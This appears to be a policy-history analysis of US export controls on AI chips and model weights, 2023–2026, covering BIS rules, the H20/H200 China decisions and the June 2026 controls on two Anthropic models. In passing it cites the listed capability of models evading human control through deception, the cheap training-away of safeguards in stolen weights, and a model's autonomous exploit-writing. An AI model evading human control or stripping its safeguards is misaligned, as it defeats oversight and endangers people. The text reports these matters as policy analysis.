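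In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a concern about foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. A year earlier, it had written about supercomputers, weapons and surveillance. Now it described "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" as particularly problematic, and said it was worried about chips that could train "frontier AI models". Developers used this language about themselves. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

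The shared vocabulary is only weak evidence of influence, because by the autumn people all over Washington were using these terms. President Biden's executive order on AI used nearly the same phrase two weeks after the rule. BIS also had different dangers in mind from Amodei, who feared that people without specialist training would make biological weapons. BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction in general, but its detailed list was about warfare between states: combat drones, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. It credited press reports, public comments and the intelligence community with identifying the weaknesses it was correcting.

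The best evidence that developers mattered comes from The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Sullivan, who did most to set the policy. He confirmed that language models changed it somewhat. He liked the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies, and he said that generative AI and large language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He also said that while in office he had met the leaders of all the frontier developers, along with sceptics, investors and academics.

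But Sullivan credited the technology and did not mention any warning. ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by early 2023, and officials could see for themselves what it did. Officials and developers may both have been reacting to the same leap in capability.

Some of the questions that BIS put to the public in October 2023 are harder to attribute to Nvidia's chips. BIS asked whether cloud companies should face new rules when a customer rents computing power to train a large model with "potential capabilities of concern", and it suggested identifying such models by their size or by the computing power or data used to train them. It also invited designs for chips that would work together in groups of, say, 256 but exchange data only very slowly with anything outside the group. A buyer could then train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones. Both ideas assume that the largest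 models pose a distinct danger, as developers had been telling Congress all summer. If the warnings influenced the 2023 rule, the influence is probably in these requests for comment, which imposed no requirements on anyone.

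## How did model weights come to be controlled in January 2025?

American policy on model weights began with voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei's Senate testimony. For models more powerful than any then on the market, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to watch for insiders who might leak them. The promises weren't legally binding and didn't cover exports. The White House and the companies negotiated them together, so the text doesn't show which side first thought of protecting weights.

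Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards, often for a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. Meta's LLaMA weights had already leaked online in March 2023, so officials could have worried about weights without any warning from a developer.

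### A number and a list of dangers

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's order on AI, turned part of the promise into a legal duty. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. The order restricted nothing, but it gave the government a definition of a dangerous model and an accompanying compute threshold.

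The number was high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and if a company gets 40% of that in practice, the computing time needed is:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

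Both the number and the definition resemble those in a paper from three months earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example of where regulators might draw the line, and listed four dangerous capabilities: letting non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing tailored disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order leaves out disinformation and lists the other three in the same sequence. Its last item is the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

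Two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. The officials who drafted the order had probably read the paper, or the same people worked on both. Of the paper's 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. The shared phrase is much better evidence that developers' ideas reached the government than anything in the chip rules of 2022 and 2023.

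The paper is weaker evidence about developers' warnings. Most of its authors worked at universities, think tanks and a law firm, and one, Kevin Wolf, had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. They said that their employers did not necessarily agree with them, and that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such severe capabilities. The paper was therefore a forecast rather than a report on any company's model. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. The ideas seem to have come from a group of researchers in which developers' staff were prominent but which no developer controlled.

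### The question of open weights

Weights are difficult to control because some companies give theirs away. The executive order required the Commerce Department to study this problem, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, did the work. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the report it published in July 2024, sets out the government's options, which included banning the wide distribution of some weights, controlling their export, and licensing the firms that received them.

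The agency chose none of these for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It in effect applied Hoefer's test of incremental risk by comparing open weights with closed models and search engines, and developers' forecasts were not enough to meet that test.

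The AI Diffusion Rule, six months later, also did not control open weights. The NTIA report may not have been the reason, since the export regulations already exempted most published technology, as they had with GPT-2. But the exemption meant that the first control on weights would apply to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed and often warned about AI's dangers, and not to Meta, which published its own.

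### How the control on weights worked

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling the export of model weights. BIS added the weights to its control list under a new code, 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, calls this the first export control on AI models.

The rule exempted open models and those trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were above the threshold. The threshold could therefore rise automatically as open models improved. If somebody published a model as capable as one that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations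 than that would no longer be controlled. This made no difference in January 2025, because Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had taken only 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

This, too, comes close to a test of incremental risk. BIS asked whether a foreign buyer could already download an equally good model, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A developer's report that its model had a dangerous ability would not have affected whether the control applied.

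The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to send the weights of listed models anywhere in the world, with a large exception. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could move weights between their own secure facilities almost anywhere, but not to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications for companies from all other countries, so in this respect it would treat Indian and Polish companies the same way as Chinese ones.

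If a company abroad trained a sufficiently large model on chips subject to US controls, the rule also required a licence for the weights. BIS warned American cloud providers that renting out computing power for such training could make them accomplices to a violation.

The controls restricted American developers only lightly. They could still sell customers abroad access to their models over the internet, which is how most of them make their money. Their regular foreign employees could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence. The main new burden was security: guards or intrusion alarms, background checks, a programme against insider threats, and no windows in the rooms that held the servers.

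An unusual security requirement made companies limit how fast data could leave any system through which someone might reach the weights. If a thief could extract the weights through such a system in six months or less, the company had to restrict the connection to a tightly defined interface. At a steady rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, extracting one terabyte of weights would take six months.

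### The chip tiers

Most of the rule covered chips, and it divided countries into three tiers. The 18 partners could buy almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo could buy almost no chips. For each country in the middle tier, BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota was equivalent to about 50,000 of them. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington suitable assurances.

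Two other channels did not count against the quota. A customer could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company that BIS had vetted could build data centres in a middle-tier country, with up to about 320,000 H100s there by 2027. The large American cloud companies could instead apply for a single worldwide authorisation, but then had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

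### Where the reasons came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) with what models might let people do. Citing an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, BIS wrote that AI could support military applications, "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction, assist cyberattacks, and help governments spy on their own people. Only the point about non-experts depends on the claim Amodei made to the Senate in 2023, and the October 2022 rule did not include that point.

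The matches between developers' language and the government's vary a good deal in strength.

| Element | Earlier source with developers' involvement | Government text | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 order and 2025 rule | The same number |
| Weapons made by non-experts | Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 order and 2025 rule | The same idea; the two government texts share wording |
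| Models evading human control | Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 order, but not the dangers BIS listed when it introduced the 2025 rule | Nearly word for word, then dropped |
| Limits on how fast weights can leak out | RAND, which interviewed 14 senior staff at frontier developers | 2025 rule | The same technique |
| Stronger security for more capable models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks of late 2023 | 2025 rule | Thematic only |
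| Country tiers for chips | None | 2025 rule | No match |

The safety frameworks resemble the BIS controls only in theme. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie precautions to what a model can do in tests, whereas BIS based its controls on how much computation was used to train a model and how it compared with open models.

The limit on leaks is more telling, because BIS probably would not have included such a contested technique if it had simply copied ordinary security standards. RAND found that experts disagreed heatedly about it, with some calling it an incredibly useful tool and others saying it was both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND also interviewed national security personnel and thanked both Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to Biden, so company staff and officials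 were contributing to the same study. But a security engineer could recommend limiting leaks to protect weights from theft without any view on whether models are dangerous.

Developers' findings could also have entered BIS's reasons for the rule through an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which BIS cited in the preamble. The executive order had commissioned that report and told the department to consult private AI laboratories, among others. Anthropic had been briefing officials on its biological weapons tests since 2023.

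Of the four routes by which a warning could lead to a control, the evidence is strongest for developers supplying expert information, mostly through intermediaries. There is also decent evidence that developers' staff helped set the agenda in 2023. Evidence that developers directly advocated the weights control is harder to find. The closest thing to an early request was Amodei's advice to the Senate to secure the supply chain all the way to the finished models, which was very general.

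BIS would probably have imposed some control on weights eventually, even without developers' warnings. A country that can't buy the chips to train a frontier model may try to copy one instead, so anyone who believed in the chip controls had a reason to protect weights as well. On the day of the announcement, Sullivan spoke of keeping "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries and of stopping circumvention, both of which had concerned him since 2022. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) attributes the rule to a broad interagency process. The rule's threshold, its emphasis on non-experts and perhaps its timing owe more to developers and the researchers around them than to the chip policy.

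### The fight over the rule

Few people argued about the controls on model weights. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule, but it is mostly about chips and gives weights little more than a clause recommending "appropriate export restrictions".

Anthropic warned that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes. In a footnote, it added that the model still made several critical errors and could give only limited help. Anthropic also predicted that "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could arrive by late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the United States therefore had to restrict chips immediately.

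It asked for three changes:

- Middle-tier countries with good security should be able to earn more chips, for instance by signing agreements with Washington against smuggling.
- BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s, an order worth about $40 million, below which no one reviewed a sale.
- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic also urged the government not to suspend the rule while revising it, because Chinese companies would use the delay to stockpile.

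Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was poor. The smuggler it cited who wore a false pregnant belly was carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when by Anthropic's own figures an H100 cost about $23,500. At that price, they can't have been mainly chips for training frontier models. A $390 million case in Singapore over servers containing Nvidia chips was more relevant, though prosecutors had yet to prove it.

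Nvidia used this against Anthropic, dismissing the stories as "tall tales". America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", its spokesperson said, according to Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025). Nvidia was accusing Anthropic of seeking a commercial advantage, and Anthropic's comment gave the accusation some support. It had argued that chips were too scarce for companies to build enough data centres both in America and abroad, and that the rule would keep the construction in America. That argument is about industrial policy and doesn't depend on whether Claude can help make a weapon.

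Oracle, which sells cloud computing, also opposed the rule. In *America Last?*, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) wrote that the technology industry and the China hawks fully agreed on the importance of beating China. They disagreed about whether limiting American sales to the rest of the world would help. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the quotas for middle-tier countries but keep the security requirements. Google complained that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers.

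OpenAI took a position between Anthropic's and theirs. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, it proposed keeping the three tiers but admitting more countries to the top one. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned of catastrophic risks and wanted some version of the rule, but they disagreed about how many foreign customers should get chips freely. Google DeepMind's chief executive had signed the same extinction statement as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Google wanted much looser controls. Companies that sold more cloud computing abroad liked the quotas less, so positions on the rule followed business interests at least as closely as views on risk.

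### How the rule ended

The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on its first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in place a little longer because officials wanted to rewrite it but disagreed about how. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described several competing factions and possible outcomes ranging from repeal to separate deals in which the United States would trade chips for concessions on other matters.

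On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Companies had been due to start complying on 15 May, so nobody needed a licence under 4E091.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS as saying that the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS also complained that the rule imposed burdensome requirements and offended dozens of countries that Biden had placed in the second tier. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, on a tour of Gulf states that were in that tier and wanted large numbers of AI chips. Lobbying by chipmakers and cloud companies could explain this outcome, as could trade bargaining, and the public record makes it hard to tell their effects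 apart.

Anthropic's warning evidently did not prevent the rule's rescission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not even have properly considered it, because the agency announced the rescission two days before the deadline for public comments. BIS (2025) received 67 comments. Its reasons for the rescission were diplomacy and the rule's cost to American companies, which officials could act on without deciding whether the models were dangerous. BIS did not dispute Anthropic's test results or forecast in giving those reasons.

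BIS also gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, which had attracted little of the opposition. The administration dropped the control because it was part of a rule that officials disliked for other reasons. If they had considered stolen weights as dangerous as the 2025 preamble described, they could have kept the control and dropped the quotas. This suggests that the developers' ideas had become policy under Biden without gaining much support among his officials' successors.

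The promised formal repeal took eighteen months. BIS removed 4E091 and the country tiers from the regulations in November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips (National Law Review, 2026). The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, but the department's letter to the company relied on other provisions.

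## Why were chip sales to China loosened in 2025 while the warnings grew stronger?

So many companies and governments disliked the AI Diffusion Rule that its end in May 2025 is only weak evidence about how seriously officials took developers' warnings. Chip sales to China are a better test. Anthropic asked the US government to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. The government stopped the sales in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in December agreed to let China buy the H200, which is almost six times as powerful. Over the same period, Anthropic described its own models in increasingly alarming terms. This is evidence against the view that warnings strongly influence export controls.

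### What the developers wanted

Amodei argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, that chip controls now mattered more than before and should be tightened. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and had apparently cost far less to train. Some observers concluded that the controls had failed.

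Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold every year. Commentators were comparing V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, with American models about a year older. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which Amodei treated as worth another factor of two. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much, so DeepSeek had only kept up with the trend.

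According to Amodei, companies respond to falling costs by training better models for the same money or more, rather than by buying fewer chips. He expected AI that was "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States did and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, America and its allies would be ahead, perhaps for a long time, because AI systems could help build their successors.

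DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H20, H100 and H200. The chips cost around $1 billion. Amodei thought China could hide a trade of that size but not one of $100 billion, so he believed well-enforced controls could still keep it from getting millions of chips. He also said the H20, which was still legal to sell to China, should be banned.

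The essay combines a forecast with advocacy. The main danger it describes is Chinese military dominance, which is much closer to Sullivan's 2022 remarks than to Amodei's Senate testimony about biological weapons.

Anthropic addressed both subjects in its 6 March submission to the White House for a planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) reported on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and described tests in which R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic said that R1 was not capable enough to threaten national security, but it worried about what a later model that behaved the same way might do.

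The submission then asked the government to control the H20. Anthropic conceded that the chip was worse than the H100 for the first stage of training, but said it was excellent at generating text. Generating text quickly had also become important for training, because developers teach a model to reason by having it produce many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones.

In its own submission a week later, OpenAI (2025) proposed barring China from American AI systems and coordinating bans on Huawei's chips in other countries. It warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". But most of its export proposals were about winning customers in the rest of the world, so of the developers, Anthropic pressed hardest for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

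Officials stopped H20 chip sales to China in April 2025. In May, Anthropic issued its warning about Claude Opus 4 and weapons of mass destruction. Officials therefore had a more serious capability report when they allowed the sales again in July than they had in April.

### What the government decided

| Date | Decision | Reason officials gave | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Chinese supercomputers might use it | The United States raised tariffs on China to 125% the same day |
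| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will get licences | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology; a deal on rare-earth magnets | Huang had met Trump four days earlier |
| 8–11 August 2025 | First H20 licences; government to get 15% of revenue | The H20 is "obsolete" | Huang had met Trump on 6 August |
| 8 December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers; government to get 25% | American jobs, security and leadership in AI | Huang had lobbied for months |
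| 15 January 2026 | BIS replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review | Strengthening American technology while protecting security | Members of both parties objected |

Nvidia heavily cut the H20's computing power to meet the October 2023 export limits but gave the chip fast memory. This made it poor for training large models but good for running them.

The April control is the decision Anthropic is most likely to have influenced. It came 34 days after the company asked for it, and its scope fits Anthropic's technical argument. According to Nvidia, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. Earlier rules had mainly restricted chips based on computing power, on which the H20 scored low.

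But officials who wanted to stop the H20 would have needed a measure like this whether or not they had read Anthropic's submission. They cited the risk of supercomputers, as BIS had since 2022. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld connect that concern with the H20's fast links to other chips, and report that the Commerce Department also restricted AMD's comparable MI308 chip.

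Others had drawn the same conclusion from R1 as Anthropic. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the H20 decisions, describes a camp in Washington that took R1 as a reason to extend the controls to chips for running models. McKay reports in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* that Howard Lutnick, who became Trump's commerce secretary, voiced concerns about DeepSeek on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Anthropic may have strengthened a case that officials were already making, but no public record shows that it changed their decision.

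The control was easy to undo because the government had imposed it by is-informed letter and, as of July, had not followed up with a general rule. Officials could reverse it by granting licences, without having to publish a justification or invite comments.

The Trump administration began licensing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in August 2025, in return for a share of the revenue. In Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), Trump says that he wanted 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, talked him down to 15%. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the payment amounted to an unconstitutional export tax. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also cites a law that bars the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for export licences.

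The government found a different method for the H200. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer would ship the chips to the United States for inspection, the government would collect a 25% import duty, and Nvidia would then export them to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes this route, which was probably meant to avoid the trouble with export taxes.

### How much the H200 decision gave China

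The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. According to WDEZ, it also concluded that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers that performed about as well as the best American ones, though at a higher cost. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, the January rule limited memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China could import at most half as many of the chips as American customers bought, and could not use them for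 military purposes.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that, in an interview on 20 January 2026, Amodei compared selling these chips to China with arming North Korea. This was his harshest language yet, but it came six weeks after Trump's announcement and five days after BIS published the rule, so it can't have affected either decision. At most it could have made officials more cautious about individual licences.

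Nvidia and AMD had applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) counts 272,000 for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Amodei had written that China's prospects would depend on whether it could get "millions of chips". American companies had now asked permission to sell it that many, and the government had approved over seventeen times the number of chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned when he wrote. Officials had already left a gap that Anthropic wanted them to close, and they were now also licensing sales on nearly the scale that Amodei had described as decisive.

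Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

The delay in sales doesn't show that developers' warnings had a strong influence, because the American government had already approved the sales. Beijing may have caused some of the delay. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators considered making companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing H200s. The American conditions may also have slowed sales, but they mainly concerned military use, diversion and American supply, which worried many people who didn't know about Anthropic's tests.

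### Huang, rare earths and dependence

Nvidia had a lot to gain from changing the government's mind. It sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter ending 27 April 2025, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

Huang also had unusual access to Trump, who made the decisions. The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China* reports that the two met shortly before the July reversal and again in August, two days before news that BIS had begun issuing licences. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, writes that one of their meetings produced a "breakthrough" that led the Commerce Department to lift the ban. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since Huang met Trump fairly often. Trump's own story about the haggling over 15% is better evidence, because it describes Huang as present when the terms changed.

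Freedom Bunker reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials who were drafting the H200 terms in January that he had met Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast". If the account is accurate, it connects the company, the President and the people writing the rule, which is the kind of link researchers look for in process tracing. No comparable account has surfaced of a developer's warning reaching those officials and changing their draft.

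Trade bargaining explains the timing of the July decision at least as well. In response to Trump's tariffs, China had restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. When Nvidia announced it would get its licences, Lutnick told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", as The Sun Malaysia reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip" in an interview quoted in RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025).

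These statements don't show that the government had planned the trade in April. Rhodium Group notes that officials first described the H20 ban as a bargaining chip when they were giving it up, and that Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that the US would not trade chips for rare earths. Officials may have imposed the control for security reasons and later found it useful to trade away.

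BIS reversed another export control that summer. It had told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, but withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies. The Congressional Research Service mentions both steps. China's rare-earth restrictions had given it leverage over American export controls in general. Neither the dispute over the H20 nor anything developers had said about dangerous models can explain why BIS imposed the software requirement and then withdrew it.

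Bargaining explains the H200 decision less completely. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump told China's leader, Xi Jinping, about the decision, but Trump announced no particular concession in return. By then the administration also had a theory of why selling chips was good policy.

Trump's officials thought sales would keep China dependent on American technology. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent didn't want Huawei to set the standard in other countries. If Nvidia left China, Huawei would have the market to itself and could use the income to improve its chips. Rhodium Group calls the policy a "sliding scale", in which the United States allows sales of better American chips as Chinese ones improve. Biden's officials had instead tried to hold China at a fixed level while America moved ahead.

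Amodei disputed part of this, arguing that Huawei's chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that Huawei might not be able to make enough of them even for China. Rhodium Group partly supports the second point. It cites internal US government estimates that Huawei could produce 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million of its newest chips that year. If Huawei could not make up for the lost imports, refusing to sell would leave China short of computing power.

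The sliding scale could also defeat its own purpose, because loosening limits whenever Huawei improves gives Beijing an extra reason to help Huawei improve. After three years of tightening American controls, Chinese companies had good reason to expect more. Rhodium Group doubted that they would give up on domestic chips just because they could buy H20s again. After Washington approved those sales, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip.

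Much of the disagreement is about how soon extremely capable AI will arrive. If Amodei was right that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, chips sold in 2025 could affect who built it first, and Huawei's market share in 2030 would be a secondary concern. An official who expected slower progress could reasonably care more about Huawei. Officials did not dispute Anthropic's findings in the reasons they gave for loosening the controls. An official could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still approve the sale, because the tests measured what models could do, not how quickly Huawei would catch up.

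The same Anthropic submission had more success on other subjects. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for data centres, government use of AI and safety testing, and said many of the recommendations reflected its own. It then repeated that strict export controls were still necessary. Anthropic had an interest in claiming credit, and other companies had asked for some of the same things, but it seems to have got more of what it wanted where the administration already agreed and Nvidia had no reason to object.

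### The fight over the Gain AI Act

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wanted Congress to restrict chip sales by adding the Gain AI Act to the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on the chips. Nvidia could still have sold to China with the government's permission, but Chinese customers would have had to wait when chips were scarce.

Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff in private that it did too. All three needed large numbers of chips, so they had a commercial reason to want priority over Chinese buyers. Microsoft had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas because they would have limited its business abroad, and it could support this bill without changing its view of how dangerous AI was.

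Nvidia led the campaign against the bill, with White House backing. Congressional negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill. If Nvidia spent $5 million, as Banks says, the campaign cost about a tenth of one per cent of what the company had earned from the H20 in a single quarter.

In late 2025, Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States. Banks reminded him of the remark at a Senate hearing in December 2026. Eastland reports that Huang did not recall it and said he did not know the bill's details. By then, he was telling senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

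The episode shows that the H20 and H200 decisions rested on more than Huang's friendship with Trump, because Nvidia could also win in Congress against a Republican senator and some of its own largest customers. The White House helped, though, and the public record does not show whether Nvidia would have won without that help.

Warnings about dangerous models had little to do with the Gain AI Act's design. Someone could support giving Americans priority because they think AI is a valuable industry, without having an opinion on whether it can help make weapons. Part of the idea survived in January, when BIS tied the number of chips China could import to the number sold in the United States. The Act's supporters may have influenced that condition, but it is better evidence of concern about American supply than of concern about what a model might do.

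### Did the warnings keep Blackwell chips out of China?

Nvidia's customers in China still could not buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Developers could argue that without their warnings Trump would have allowed those too.

In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its Blackwell chip that was 30% to 50% less powerful. By December he had decided against including Blackwell, or its successor Rubin, in the H200 deal. The January rule applied only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so it excluded any new, weakened Blackwell designed for China, even one that met the performance limits.

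Administration officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a news report carried by LexisNexis. A compromise implies that someone was arguing for restraint, and Anthropic was doing so publicly, as were members of Congress from both parties. A letter from the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected even to the H200, quoting the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications".

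Trump said Blackwell was too far ahead of other chips to sell to China. He called it "super-duper advanced" and said that no competitor had its processing power and probably wouldn't for five years. The National (2025) reports that he based this assessment on his conversations with Huang. Nvidia's praise of its own chip may therefore have done as much as any developer's warning to keep it out of China.

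Selling China older chips while withholding the best ones also partly restored American policy from before 2022, and security officials could have recommended it without any forecast from Anthropic. Blackwell's exclusion is therefore almost as likely if the warnings had no effect as if they mattered, which makes it very weak evidence of their influence.

The best place to look for an effect of the developers' warnings would be between August and December 2025, when Trump went from considering sales of a weakened Blackwell to China to excluding the chip. A memo or a participant's account of that change could show that a developer's argument persuaded someone. The public explanations refer to America's lead, Huawei and the needs of American customers, and an official could have had all of those concerns without believing Anthropic's forecast.

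## What happened when the United States put two Anthropic models under export control?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic, an American company, had released three days earlier. It withdrew the controls 18 days later. Five months before imposing them, the department had opened the way for sales of H200 chips to China. This time the government was restricting a model whose abilities the developer had itself called dangerous, so it matters what each side knew and when.

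### The April announcement

On 7 April Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected others to reach the same level soon, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

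Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

The company published test results the same day. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put each program in an isolated environment, told the model in a short paragraph to look for a security flaw, then left it to work alone. One test measured how often a model could write working code to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded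 181 times and came close another 29 times.

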